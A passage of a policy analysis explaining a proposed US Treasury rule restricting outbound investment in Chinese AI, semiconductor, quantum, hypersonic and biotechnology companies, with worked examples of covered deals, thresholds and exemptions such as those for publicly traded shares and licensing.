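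### What counts as developing a system

Part 850 defines "develop" as engaging in any stage before serial production, and its examples include "substantive modification" and "integration design". That definition suits chips and machine tools, which are designed and then manufactured. It fits software awkwardly because a company may change its model every week and never reach anything that resembles serial production.

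The definition of an AI system makes the difficulty worse because it includes applications that run only partly on a model. A company can therefore develop an AI system by writing such an application, without training a model. Read literally, this would cover a startup that pays for access to someone else's chatbot and builds a travel-planning app on top of it. Without the carve-out, limiting the rule to companies that "develop" AI would exclude very few software companies.

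Today, wrongly deciding that a company is not a developer often has no effect. Even if the travel startup counts as a developer, its app must also meet one of the tests for purpose or compute before the investor has to do anything. Under the draft, developing the system would be enough for the ban to apply, so an investor who made the same mistake would be making a banned investment. The most important details for AI investors to look for in the final rule are therefore how it defines "develop" and whether it keeps the fine-tuning carve-out.

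Some situations are fairly easy. A restaurant chain that buys a chatbot to take reservations is a user. A lab that trains a model from scratch is a developer. Between them are several common business models that the final rule ought to address:

- A company trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model is new, although most of what it can do came from elsewhere.
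- A company writes agent software that gives another company's model instructions, tools and a memory, and never alters the model. Manus described its product in roughly these terms.
- A carmaker buys a complete self-driving system and designs the car around it. It has trained nothing, but "integration design" describes its work quite well.
- A supermarket chain has a few data scientists who built a model to forecast demand for fresh food. It doesn't sell the model to anyone.

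The supermarket chain's forecasting model doesn't meet any of the current tests. But the current rules don't require listed work to make up a minimum share of a company's business, so a single in-house model that did meet one could make the chain a covered company. A ban on investing in developers of any AI system might therefore prevent an American from buying a stake in a grocer. Treasury probably doesn't want that result, and it could avoid it by exempting systems that a company builds only for its own civilian use, or by requiring AI to make up a meaningful part of the company's business.

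### The argument over thresholds

Rhodium's analysts say the metrics were dropped because the technology is moving too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. Two Chinese models provide good evidence of this. The smaller is part of Qwen3, a family that Alibaba released in April 2025 and trained on about 36 trillion tokens. It has only 1.7 billion parameters and can run on a phone, yet the formula gives it 3.7 × 10²³ operations, nearly four times the notice threshold. The other, Kimi K2, was among the strongest open-weight models when it came out, but it stayed well below the threshold for a ban. The test therefore flags a model that can run on a phone but still allows American investment in a frontier lab, so it is not a very good measure of danger.

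One option is to keep the thresholds and update them. In 2024, the US-China Business Council asked for regular re-evaluation so that only the most advanced applications would remain covered. It also suggested a licensing system or similar program that would allow investment in companies that could show they would not divert their technology.

Regularly updating the compute thresholds may not be enough, because there are reasons to move them in both directions. Developers use more compute every year, so singling out the leaders would require higher thresholds. But developers also need less compute to reach any given level of ability, so keeping a particular ability out of the wrong hands would require lower ones. Distillation makes compute an even weaker measure of ability, since a small model can pick up some of a large model's skill without the large model's training compute counting toward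 its own total. Treasury also needed more than a year to write the current rules, so a threshold that has to go through full rulemaking each time it changes would usually be out of date.

Compute is also difficult for an investor to verify. An outsider can't count the operations in a training run after the fact and has to rely on the company's figures. A company that wants American investment has an incentive to report 9 × 10²⁴ operations rather than 1.1 × 10²⁵. The investor can ask for training records or write a warranty into the contract, but a warranty from a Chinese startup offers limited protection.

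This argument is weaker than the one about speed. Many companies are so far from the ban threshold that a twofold error in estimating their compute wouldn't move them across it, and the end-use tests don't depend on compute. Under a flat ban, the investor would also still have to trust the company. To learn whether a target retrained a model or only wrote instructions for it, the investor would have to examine engineering work that is just as hard to see from outside.

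The main objection to a flat ban is that it would treat harmless software like dangerous software. In 2024 Treasury tried to avoid this by covering companies whose AI could pose significant security risks "without broadly capturing" those that develop AI only for consumer or other civilian uses, according to an article carried by LexBlog. The current rules do not cover a company that trains a model to recognise diseased tomato plants, but the draft would put it in the same tier as one that trains a model to guide missiles.

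One reply comes from the 2024 final rule, in which US Treasury described the risk as greatest in a country whose government tries to direct companies to obtain technology for national security goals and to compel them to share it with the military and security services. If Beijing can do this, a company's civilian intentions offer little protection, and a test based on them looks naive. This is a serious concern for general-purpose models, since the army can use the same language model as a bank. It applies much less to the tomato company, because a model that recognises leaf mould would be of little use to an army even if the company handed it over.

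A recent export control shows that the government can make finer distinctions. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online retailers and social media companies, from a new licence requirement because they "do not pose the same national security threat". Treasury can't easily dismiss this as another department's view, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. Less than four weeks earlier, Treasury had proposed to ban investment in developers of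 any SI system, a category that would seem to include recommender systems.

One reason to treat investment more strictly than chips is that a chip exemption can be tied to what the chips do, while a company can spend the money it raises however it chooses. A social media company could raise American capital for its recommender system and use it to train a frontier language model. Treasury could address this by limiting the exemption to companies that develop only low-risk systems, but investors would then have to keep checking that this remained true.

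Treasury would also lose information under the flat ban. The roughly 100 notifications it received covered both the AI and chip industries, and under the draft those about AI developers would stop. Officials would no longer learn from the filings which Chinese AI companies Americans were investing in and what those companies were building. Any investment that continued would either fall under an exception or be illegal, and in both cases the investor would be unlikely to file a notice.

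Whether this is a large loss is debatable. Around five filings a month give Treasury limited information about the market, and they come from investors who were already careful enough to comply. Amidi hadn't filed, so Treasury found that deal through its own market monitoring. Still, filings contain details about the deal and the technology that officials would struggle to get elsewhere, and Treasury would lose them just as it began to regulate a much wider range of companies.

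The argument from fast progress is a good reason to stop relying on compute, but it doesn't explain why the ban should cover every AI developer. Treasury could drop the compute thresholds, keep the ban on investment in military and surveillance systems, and require notice of investments in all other AI developers. Investors wouldn't have to estimate anyone's training compute, the tomato company could still raise American money, and Treasury would receive more filings than it does now. Commenters could cite the COINS Act's preference for the least burdensome rule when proposing this version.

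Supporters of the flat ban can make a strong argument that the notice tier wouldn't stop any investment. An American fund could back Moonshot, or a lab with a model ten times the size of Kimi K2, just by filing a form. To block those investments without also banning investment in the tomato company, Treasury would need a way to distinguish frontier labs from other companies, and it has just proposed dropping the only one it had.

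## Chips, supercomputing and the other listed technologies

The draft keeps separate ban and notice tiers for chips, divided by technical limits, but would drop that structure for AI. Americans could still invest in many Chinese chip companies if they filed a notice, though more companies would be off limits than today. The COINS Act itself barely separates the two tiers. In Pillsbury's comparison, its ban category is "advanced semiconductor technology and microelectronics" and its notice category is the same phrase without "advanced".

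### Design and fabrication

Engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out AI processors, which can have tens of billions of transistors. A few American and European companies dominate the market for this software, and in May 2025 the US government cut off their sales to China for about six weeks. Design software from Chinese companies would make another cut-off less harmful to China. The current rules ban American investment in any Chinese company that develops such software, however basic the product.

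For companies that design chips, the current rules borrow a limit from export controls. The Commerce Department multiplies the operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. In October 2023 it set the main limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100, an AI processor from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

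Investment in a Chinese company that designs a chip as powerful as the A100 therefore falls in the ban tier, while investment in the designer of a somewhat weaker chip usually requires only a notice. An investor can check a chip's performance on its data sheet, which is much easier than estimating training compute.

For companies that fabricate chips, the limits mostly depend on the process node, the name for a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes carry a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. According to Pillsbury, the current ban applies to companies that make:

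- logic chips, which do the calculating, at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with "non-planar" transistors, which stand up from the surface of the chip
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features) of 18 nm or less
- NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers

Rhodium Group describes the draft's chip provisions as an expansion, so these bans presumably carry over, though one may narrow. Part 850 bans investment in makers of front-end equipment, the machines that turn a blank wafer into finished circuits, if they design it for volume production at any node. Rhodium's summary of the draft puts equipment for mature nodes, usually 28 nm and above, in the notice tier, which would loosen the current rule. The change would mostly help small specialists, because the large Chinese toolmakers also work on advanced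 equipment and would stay in the ban tier.

### Inputs for deep-ultraviolet lithography

Lithography machines print a chip's pattern onto the wafer with light. The most advanced ones use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Chinese chipmakers can't buy these machines, so they use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose wavelength is 193 nm or longer, and expose the same layer several times to get finer lines. The method is slow and wastes more chips, but SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used it to make the 7 nm processor in a Huawei phone in 2023.

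The current rules ban investment in companies that make materials, software or other inputs exclusively for EUV machines. Rhodium's analysts report that the draft would add inputs for DUV machines. These could include light sources, lenses and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The change makes sense if the aim is to slow Chinese AI chipmaking, since the existing ban covers inputs for machines that Chinese factories can't buy.

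But DUV machines also print the chips in cars and washing machines. Under the draft, an American fund could file a notice and buy into a factory that makes washing-machine chips, but it might not be allowed to invest in the company that supplies the factory's photoresist. Treasury could avoid this by limiting the ban to inputs designed for advanced nodes.

### Memory and packaging

An AI processor can only calculate as fast as memory delivers the data. Suppose a language model takes up 70 gigabytes and the processor has to read all of it to produce each token. With the high-bandwidth memory on Nvidia's H100, which delivers about 3,350 gigabytes per second, each read takes about 21 milliseconds. With ordinary server memory, at around 300 gigabytes per second, it takes more than 230 milliseconds.

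High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data quickly because its DRAM chips are stacked and placed beside the processor. Large AI companies want to avoid having expensive processors sit idle 90% of the time, waiting for data, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added export controls on some HBM, which gave Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own.

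The draft would ban investment in HBM by name. This changes little for most manufacturers, because they make advanced DRAM, which already puts them in the ban tier. Stacking the chips is also a form of advanced packaging, the joining of several chips, side by side or on top of each other, so closely that they work almost as one. Part 850 already bans investment in companies that do advanced packaging or make the equipment for it. The clearest change is for companies that only design HBM and pay others to make it. Investing in one normally requires a notice today, but the draft would ban it.

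### Compound semiconductors and radiation-hardened chips

Most chips are made of silicon. Compound semiconductors, such as silicon carbide (SiC), gallium nitride (GaN) and the wider "III-V" family (named after columns of the periodic table), combine two or more elements. They handle high voltages, high frequencies or light better than silicon does. Military radars use GaN amplifiers and electric cars use SiC power transistors. In AI data centres, both materials can cut the energy lost in converting grid power to the low voltages that processors need.

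The current rule bans investment in companies that fabricate integrated circuits from gallium-based compounds. According to Rhodium, the draft would extend the ban to companies that develop silicon carbide (SiC), gallium nitride (GaN) and III-V semiconductors. Investment in a company that designs GaN chips but outsources their manufacture, which now requires only notice to the government, would be banned. Investment in a maker of SiC power transistors would also be banned, and the current rule may not cover it at all, because a single transistor is arguably not an integrated circuit.

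The draft could also cover carmakers. BYD, the Chinese electric-car company, makes its own silicon carbide power modules. Unless the final rule sets a minimum share of a company's business that must involve listed technologies, a joint venture with a carmaker could fall under a chip ban.

Radiation-hardened chips keep working when cosmic rays or a nuclear explosion would corrupt an ordinary chip. They are used in satellites and missiles and have little to do with AI, apart from plans to put data centres in orbit. Investing in their makers often requires only a notice today, because many of the chips use old process nodes. The draft would ban such investment, for which there is a clear military case.

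### Data-centre hardware

Developers train a large model on thousands of processors at once, and the processors must keep exchanging results. Copper wires carry signals at these speeds for only a few metres, so longer links use light. The draft would place several parts of this system on the list:

- **Optical components** include the lasers that produce the light, the modulators that encode data in it and the detectors that read it.
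- **Photonic integrated circuits** put many of these components on one chip.
- **Co-packaged optics** move the conversion between electricity and light into the same package as the processor or network chip, which saves power.
- **High-performance computing interconnects** are the high-speed links that let many processors work as a single machine.

Rhodium's analysts put interconnects in the notice tier and the other three under the ban.

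American export controls have made optical links between processors more important to China. A company that can't buy the best processors can connect more of the weaker ones, as Huawei did in 2025 with CloudMatrix 384, which optically links 384 of its Ascend processors. An investor who helps a Chinese company make better optical parts may therefore help it get around a shortage of good chips.

But much of the industry serves ordinary customers. Home broadband uses similar lasers, and Zhongji Innolight, a Chinese company that is one of the largest makers of optical modules, sells to American data-centre operators. The draft restricts investment but not these sales, so it could bar Americans from funding a company whose products they depend on. A limit based on data speed or intended use would at least exempt the broadband suppliers.

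### Where each item falls

The table assumes today's bans carry over unless Rhodium's summary puts an item in a different tier. It omits the effect of government lists, which can turn a notice requirement into a ban.

| What the company does | Current rules | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Develops chip design software | Banned | Banned |
| Designs processors above the export-control limit | Banned | Banned |
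| Fabricates advanced logic, DRAM or NAND chips | Banned | Banned |
| Does advanced packaging or makes equipment for it | Banned | Banned |
| Makes front-end equipment for advanced nodes | Banned | Banned |
| Makes front-end equipment for mature nodes | Banned | Notifiable |
| Makes inputs only for EUV lithography | Banned | Banned |
| Makes inputs for DUV lithography | Mostly not covered | Banned |
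| Makes high-bandwidth memory | Banned in most cases | Banned |
| Only designs high-bandwidth memory | Notifiable | Banned |
| Makes radiation-hardened chips on old nodes | Notifiable | Banned |
| Fabricates gallium-based integrated circuits | Banned | Banned |
| Develops SiC chips, or designs GaN or other III-V chips | Notifiable if they are integrated circuits | Banned |
| Makes photonic circuits, optical components or co-packaged optics | No category of their own; some fall under other chip categories | Banned |
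| Makes high-performance computing interconnects | No category of their own; chips in them are usually notifiable | Notifiable |
| Designs, fabricates or packages any other chip | Notifiable | Notifiable |
| Tests chips for other companies | Not listed | Notifiable |
| Makes test equipment or ordinary assembly equipment | Not listed | Notifiable |

The last three rows make up a broad notice tier. Once a factory has finished a wafer, other companies often cut it up, put the chips in protective cases (packaging) and test them. Part 850 already requires notice for packaging, and the draft would add testing and the equipment for both. Almost any investment in a Chinese chip company would then require at least a notice, even if the company only tests chips for household appliances.

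Treasury would learn more about where American money goes, especially in mature-node chips, which AI servers also use to manage their power supply. Investment in any company in the notice tier could still be banned if that company or a related one appeared on a government list.

### When a listed affiliate turns a notice into a ban

Part 850 already bans an otherwise notifiable deal if the target is on certain lists. They include two from the Commerce Department: the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters generally need a licence to supply, and the Military End-User List. Rhodium's analysts report that the draft would add two more:

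- the **1260H List**, on which the Pentagon names companies it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States
- the forthcoming **list of biotechnology companies of concern**, which comes from the BIOSECURE Act. Cleary Gottlieb summarises that act as barring federal agencies from contracting with entities that use the listed companies' biotechnology products or services.

Part 850 generally checks whether the target itself is on a list. The draft would also widen this check, according to Rhodium, so that a listing of any affiliate or subsidiary of the target would be enough.

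Take an invented company, Redwing, which makes 55 nm controller chips for washing machines in Wuxi. A state-owned group holds 60% of Redwing and also owns a drone maker. An American fund wants to buy 8% of Redwing's shares in a private sale. The node is far above 16/14 nm, the transistors are flat and no other ban applies, so the deal is notifiable under both sets of rules. The lists then settle the result:

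| Who is on which list | Current rules | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Notifiable | Notifiable |
| The drone maker is on the 1260H List | Notifiable | Banned |
| The drone maker is on the Entity List | Notifiable | Banned |
| Redwing is on the 1260H List | Notifiable | Banned |
| Redwing is on the Entity List | Banned | Banned |

In the second row, Redwing and the drone maker are affiliates in the usual sense because they have the same owner, even if Redwing has never sold the drone maker a chip. If the group sold the drone maker before the fund bought its shares in Redwing, the deal would go back to the notice tier. The fund would need to check the lists again just before closing, because the Pentagon can add a name after the parties sign.

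The reach of this provision will depend on the definition of "affiliate." The Pentagon put Tencent on the 1260H List in January 2025, and Tencent holds stakes in hundreds of companies. Most of them would be unaffected if an affiliate must be under common control. But if a minority stake is enough, Tencent's listing alone could close off a large part of China's private technology sector to US investors, although AI developers would already be off limits under the separate AI ban.

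Treasury has a reasonable argument for looking beyond the target. Companies in a group can move money and engineers between them, so an investment in Redwing could free up funds for drones. The rule is also simpler to apply than a technical test, because an investor with a good ownership chart can search it for names. But a good chart is hard to get, because a Chinese state-owned group may have hundreds of subsidiaries, and a minority investor in one of them has little power to make the parent disclose the rest.

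The biotechnology list would add little at first, because the list rule affects only notifiable deals and the draft already puts the biotechnology it covers in the ban tier. The list would matter for an unusual target, such as a chip-testing company with a listed biotech affiliate, and much more if the final rule moved part of biotechnology to the notice tier.

### Supercomputing, quantum technology and hypersonics

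Part 850 already bans investment in some supercomputer companies under its chip heading, so high-performance computing, which Pillsbury's lawyers treat as new to the program, is new only as a separate sector. The limit is 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less, about the volume of a small supermarket. Roughly 1,500 of Nvidia's H100 processors reach the 64-bit limit in theory. The measure suits simulations of weather or nuclear weapons better than AI, because developers mostly train models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Treasury can set new limits for the separate sector, so an investor shouldn't assume that the present ones will stay.

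Quantum technology uses the behaviour of very small particles to compute, measure or communicate. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects government and bank data. Current rules ban nearly all covered deals involving developers of quantum computers or makers of critical parts, such as the refrigerators that cool the computers to near absolute zero. A company that makes a quantum sensor for brain scans is outside the ban unless it designs or intends the sensor for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Rhodium's analysts don't count quantum technology among the draft's main changes.

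Hypersonic systems are new to the program. Hypersonic means faster than five times the speed of sound, or about 6,100 km/h at sea level, and a weapon that can steer at that speed is hard to track and intercept. The state companies that build China's missiles have little need for American venture capital, so the ban would matter more for private companies, some of which are working on hypersonic passenger aircraft. If speed alone is the test, the category would also cover China's commercial launch industry, because every rocket that puts a satellite into orbit passes five times the speed of sound.

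### The biotechnology ban

Treasury's biotechnology ban has far fewer technical limits than its chip rules. According to WilmerHale, it would cover companies that use a biological system, or any part of one, to make or modify products including dangerous agents and toxins, explosives and propellants, biofuels, new materials such as self-repairing coatings, and nearly every kind of medicine, from vaccines to gene therapies. It would also cover brain-computer interfaces and biomanufacturing equipment. Rhodium's analysts add DNA sequencing, bioinformatics tools and laboratory automation, and note that Treasury mostly set no technical parameters.

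Read literally, this covers a lot of ordinary business. Yeast and bacteria are biological systems, so it includes a company that uses yeast to ferment maize into biofuel and one that grows bacteria to make a medicine such as insulin. The ban on brain-computer interfaces includes devices worn outside the skull, so a headband that reads brain signals to control a video game could count. Biomanufacturing equipment is one of the exceptions to this broad wording, because the draft refers to specific entries on the export-control list.

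*Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* quotes the draft's stated reasons, which are the spread of biological weapons, the development of brain-computer interfaces, harm to US supply chains, and countries of concern building their own advanced technology with military, intelligence and surveillance uses. The first is a strong reason for the entry on toxins, but it doesn't explain the entry on biofuels. The best argument for that entry is probably the one about supply chains. That argument is incomplete, because barring Americans from investing in a Chinese antibiotics maker doesn't give American hospitals another supplier.

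Rhodium's analysts say earlier officials held back from controls on biotechnology because they did not know which investments were sensitive or where to set limits. Omitting the limits spares Treasury that work but leaves investors without a way to show that a company is harmless. A vaccine maker, for example, has no figure it can cite the way a chip company can cite its 55 nm process.

American drug companies would bear much of the burden. They increasingly look to Chinese laboratories for new medicines, and the ban would not apply to their European competitors. In early 2024, the British-Swedish company AstraZeneca completed its purchase of Gracell, a Chinese developer of cell therapies, in a deal worth up to $1.2 billion. The draft rule would probably prevent an American company from making a similar acquisition. Rhodium's analysts write that Treasury is concerned about this uneven competition.

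Liu (2026) reports in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* that American companies could still license Chinese drugs. This limits their disadvantage, but they would be paying for one drug at a time, while a European rival could buy the laboratory that discovers the drugs.

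## Which kinds of deal are caught, and which are exempt

If a target has the specified Chinese ties and works on a listed technology, the investor still has to check the form of the deal, because the program covers investments but not ordinary trade. For example, the rules don't apply to an American hospital that buys software from a Chinese AI company, because the hospital is only a customer.

Part 850 lists the kinds of investment it covers, and the list will probably change little. The COINS Act uses the term "covered national security transactions" instead of "covered transactions", but the law firm Covington (2025) says the two definitions are essentially identical.

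### The covered transactions

Buying shares in a private company is the clearest case of a covered transaction. If a Boston fund pays $3 million for 2% of an unlisted chip designer in Shanghai, the purchase is covered even if the fund gets no board seat. Part 850 sets no minimum stake.

Young companies often raise money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares at a later funding round. Buying the note is a covered transaction, and converting it is a separate covered transaction if the investor bought the note on or after 2 January 2025.

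An American might buy a note from a Chinese AI startup this month, file a notice and wait for a funding round in late 2027 to convert it. If Treasury has put the flat ban on investment in AI developers into effect by then, the conversion could be illegal even though the purchase was not. The investor would be stuck with a loan to a startup that may be unable to repay it. A clause in the final rule protecting existing notes would solve this. Until Treasury adopts one, investors would be prudent to negotiate a right to repayment in cash.

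An ordinary loan is outside the program. For example, a California bank can lend a Chinese chip-testing company $10 million at a fixed interest rate. But if the bank also takes a share of the profits or the right to appoint a director, the loan works more like equity and becomes a covered transaction.

The proposed rule can also apply when an American company creates a Chinese technology company instead of buying one. If a manufacturer leases a building in Suzhou and sets up a subsidiary there to package chips, the lease is a covered transaction because it leads to a new company doing listed work. Buying a toy factory and converting it to make chips would also be covered, but renting an office for a sales team would not.

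A joint venture with a Chinese partner is covered wherever it is located, provided the American partner knows that the venture will do listed work or plans to. For example, an American manufacturer makes a covered transaction if it forms a joint venture with a Chinese property developer to build a chip-packaging plant in Malaysia, even though the plant is outside China and the developer has no technology of its own.

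The list also includes some investments in foreign funds by limited partners, who supply most of a fund's money and leave the investment decisions to its manager. Suppose an Ohio pension fund commits $30 million to a Singapore venture fund that advertises stakes in Chinese AI companies. The pension fund has made a covered transaction if it knew when it committed the money that the Singapore fund would probably invest in Chinese companies in the listed sectors, and the Singapore fund then makes an investment that would be covered if an American made it. The pension fund would not have this problem with an American venture fund, which would itself be a US person and have to follow the rules.

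### Exemptions for funds, employers and employees

Part 850 exempts a limited partner that commits no more than $2 million. The limit applies to the fund and its co-investment vehicles together, so committing $1.5 million to each of two parallel vehicles would exceed it. In principle, though, a hundred Americans acting independently could each put $2 million into the Singapore fund, which could use the $200 million for deals that none of them could make directly.

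A larger investor needs a binding promise that the fund will not use the investor's money for deals that a US person could not make or would have to report. Funds can keep this promise by leaving the American investor out of those deals and using the other partners' money instead. The Ohio pension fund could therefore still commit its $30 million if it negotiated the promise before signing.

Companies can also keep funding subsidiaries they already have. If an American company's Shanghai subsidiary was designing chips before 2 January 2025, the parent may send it money to continue that work. The parent may also fund work that isn't on the list, but it may not use the exemption to move the subsidiary into a new listed field.

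The cut-off date in the final rule will matter a great deal to American drugmakers. Many opened laboratories in China before the program existed, and Part 850 has never covered biotechnology. If Treasury kept the January 2025 date, a laboratory that lawfully began listed work in spring 2026 could lose its parent's funding. A date close to the start of the new rule would avoid that.

An American engineer who works for a Beijing AI lab may accept shares or options as pay and exercise the options later. But buying extra shares with her savings is an ordinary covered transaction.

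Part 850 also exempts a buyout if an American purchases every Chinese-held interest in a company and the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards. When Meta bought Manus, it said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, which is close to what the exemption requires. The buyer of a company that stays in China can't use the exemption, because the company remains covered whoever owns it.

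The Treasury Secretary can grant two other exemptions. The first is for certain deals involving a third country that addresses the same security risk through its own measures. This could help an American who wants to invest in a Japanese company with a large Chinese shareholder, for instance, but only if the Secretary has designated Japan. The second is for a particular deal that the Secretary exempts in the national interest. An investor can ask for this exemption but would be unwise to set a deal timetable that depends on getting it.

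The COINS Act largely retains the existing exceptions and the power to waive the rules in the national interest, according to *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, a memo by Egan, Leiter and colleagues at the law firm Skadden. The main addition is an exemption for banks' ancillary services, such as underwriting, in which a bank helps a company sell new shares and may briefly hold some of them itself.

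### The $50,000 threshold

The current rules set no minimum value for a direct investment, so they covered the stake of about $92,000 over which Amidi paid a penalty. The $50,000 figure in Part 850 applies to the test for parent companies, not to the size of a deal.

The draft adds a $50,000 threshold for deals, but accounts conflict on what it exempts. The Associated Press, in a story on ABC News, reports that the rule would apply only to investments above that amount. According to another account, smaller deals would be exempt only from the notification requirement, so banned investments would remain banned at any size.

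The difference matters most to angel investors and to startup employees who want to invest alongside their friends. If an American put $30,000 into an unlisted Chinese company that tests chips, the deal would be in the notice tier, and the investor would have nothing to file under either account. If the same person put $30,000 into a Chinese company that develops an AI system, the investment would be legal under the Associated Press's account and illegal under the other.

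Exempting small deals only from notification fits the program's design better than also exempting them from the ban. Treasury reserves the ban for acute risks, and an experienced engineer who invests $30,000 may bring a startup more useful contacts than a passive fund that invests $3 million. Treasury loses little by not hearing about a small notifiable deal. However, a threshold that also lifted the ban would spare officials from pursuing trivial sums, and $50,000 pays for very little AI training.

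This fit with the program's design doesn't settle what the draft means, and an investor who relies on the more generous account could make a prohibited investment. It is safer to assume that the bans have no minimum. The final rule should also specify whether several payments to the same company count together, because otherwise an investor could put in $49,000 every few months.

### Shares in listed companies

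The largest exemption by far is for publicly traded securities. Part 850 exempts any security traded on an exchange or over the counter, in any country or currency. An American can buy shares in a Chinese AI company on the Hong Kong stock exchange without telling Treasury, even if a private stake in the same company would be illegal. ABC News reports that the draft would also exclude stock purchases.

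The investor loses the exemption if the shares come with rights beyond "standard minority shareholder protections", such as the right to avoid dilution by buying more shares. Rights granted by local company law are harder to classify. In some places, for example, anyone with a stake of, say, 5% can nominate directors. In 2024 Treasury suggested that an investor with such a right could lose the exemption even without using it. This was a problem for large asset managers, which could lose the exemption just by buying more shares.

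Treasury withdrew that guidance on 23 December 2025, as Egan and colleagues report. A right to nominate directors is now acceptable if similar shareholders generally have it, but a right to *appoint* a director is not, because the holder can put someone on the board without other shareholders' votes.

The same guidance extended the exemption to three other ways of investing in a listed company:

- **New shares from a company that is already listed.** The shares must be of the same class as those already trading and interchangeable with them.
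- **Convertible notes**, if they convert only into publicly traded shares.
- **American depositary receipts**, which are certificates that represent shares in a foreign company, if the receipts themselves are publicly traded.

In each case the investor must still have no more than the standard protections.

### Buying before, during and after a Hong Kong listing

Two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026, and each raised more than $500 million. For an American investing in either one, the timing of the purchase mattered as much as the company.

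The exemption doesn't apply to shares bought before a listing, because they are still private. This is true even if the company has already set its first day of trading, or the investor plans to hold the shares until then. If the investment is in the ban tier when the investor makes it, a later listing doesn't make it legal.

Once trading begins, the exemption covers all share purchases on the exchange. This includes purchases of shares in Zhipu, even though the Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List in January 2025. The provision on government lists bans only deals that would otherwise require notification, and exempt purchases do not require it.

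Shares sold in the listing itself are difficult to classify, because investors order them before trading starts and receive them at about the time it does. Under the December 2025 guidance, a bank that temporarily holds shares as part of underwriting the listing does not make a covered transaction. The guidance also exempts new shares from a company that has already listed, but only because identical shares already trade, so that reasoning doesn't extend to investors in a first listing.

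Treasury publishes this guidance as FAQs on its website and can change it without a new rulemaking, as it did that December. An American who wants to order shares in a listing should therefore read the current FAQs first. An investor who waits until trading begins doesn't need to rely on the guidance, but may have to pay more for the shares.

A separate sanctions program can still block purchases of listed shares. Americans may not buy publicly traded securities of companies on Treasury's Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List. Egan and colleagues write that the COINS Act requires Treasury to assess whether companies on other security lists, including the Entity List, belong on this one too. The act also requires American investors to sell their holdings in companies on the list within a period that Treasury will set. Zhipu's shareholders have more reason to watch Treasury's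 assessment than the October proposal.

### The dispute over public securities

One argument for the exemption is that small shareholders in a listed company pass on little know-how and few contacts. Their money usually doesn't reach the company either. For example, an investor who buys $1 million of MiniMax shares on the exchange pays the seller of those shares.

There is also a practical argument for an exemption, because American pension savers hold Chinese shares through index funds that track thousands of companies. Without an exemption, a fund manager would have to classify each company's technology and follow every change in its ownership. Under the draft, the manager might also have to sell shares in a supermarket chain that has its own forecasting model.

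The objection is that listed companies also raise capital by selling new shares, and the buyer's money goes straight to the company. Suppose a Hong Kong-listed AI lab sells $400 million of new shares to pay for computing power, and an American fund buys $40 million of them. The fund has paid for a tenth of the new computing power, but its purchase is exempt under the December guidance.

Even trading between investors has some effect on the company. American demand pushes up the share price, so the company can raise the same amount of money by issuing fewer shares, and the shares it gives to employees are worth more. That demand also helps early backers sell at a profit and invest the money in other startups.

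Defenders of the exemption can argue that buyers in other countries would take the shares if Americans didn't. This is persuasive for a large, well-known company, whose share price would probably fall only slightly, but less so for a smaller one that struggles to find buyers for a new issue. The same argument would also apply to private investment, which the program restricts anyway.

The argument about know-how justifies exempting purchases on the exchange much better than it justifies exempting new shares. A fund that buys $40 million of new shares may well be passive, but the draft would ban a fund from buying a small stake in a private lab even if it never spoke to the founders. Treasury could treat the two alike by exempting trades between investors and applying the ordinary rules to new shares. This would leave index funds mostly unaffected, but it would burden active managers, who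 would have to find out where each block of shares came from, and listed Chinese companies that develop some AI but do no work of military interest.

If Treasury leaves the exemption as it is, the flat ban on private AI investment would give Chinese labs a new reason to go public early. A lab that American venture funds can't back could still sell shares to American asset managers after its first day of trading. The program would keep out the investors most likely to offer advice and contacts, as it was originally meant to, but it would do less to limit the labs' funding.

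### Why licensing falls outside the rule

A plain licence for a drug or a patent is not a covered transaction, because the company taking the licence does not acquire shares, lend money on equity-like terms or form a joint venture. It pays for the right to use the drug or patent, usually with an upfront payment, further payments when the product passes certain stages, and royalties on sales. When Treasury first consulted on the program in August 2023, it named intellectual-property licensing among the activities it did not intend to cover.

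Companies in which Americans may not invest can still receive very large payments from them. In 2025 Pfizer agreed to pay 3SBio, a Chinese drugmaker listed in Hong Kong, $1.25 billion upfront for rights to a cancer drug, and to buy $100 million of its shares. If the draft rule had been in force, it would not have covered the licence, but the share purchase would probably have been illegal unless it met the conditions for public securities.

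3SBio can spend the licence payment on research as freely as money from a shareholder. If the aim is to limit the capital that reaches Chinese companies, treating the two payments so differently makes little sense. A better argument for the distinction is that the American company gets a particular product for its money and the technology moves towards the United States, whereas a shareholder gets a claim on everything the company does later and has a reason to help it succeed.

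Industry insiders expect the proposal to leave traditional licences for Chinese drugs largely unaffected, but say it could reshape deals that involve American equity, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Drug Licensing Boom Seen Intact* (2026). One such deal is the "NewCo", in which investors set up a new company outside China to develop a Chinese drug. The Chinese drugmaker typically licenses the drug to the new company and receives shares in it as part of the payment. The proposal would affect this popular model, according to *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt* (Barrie, 2026).

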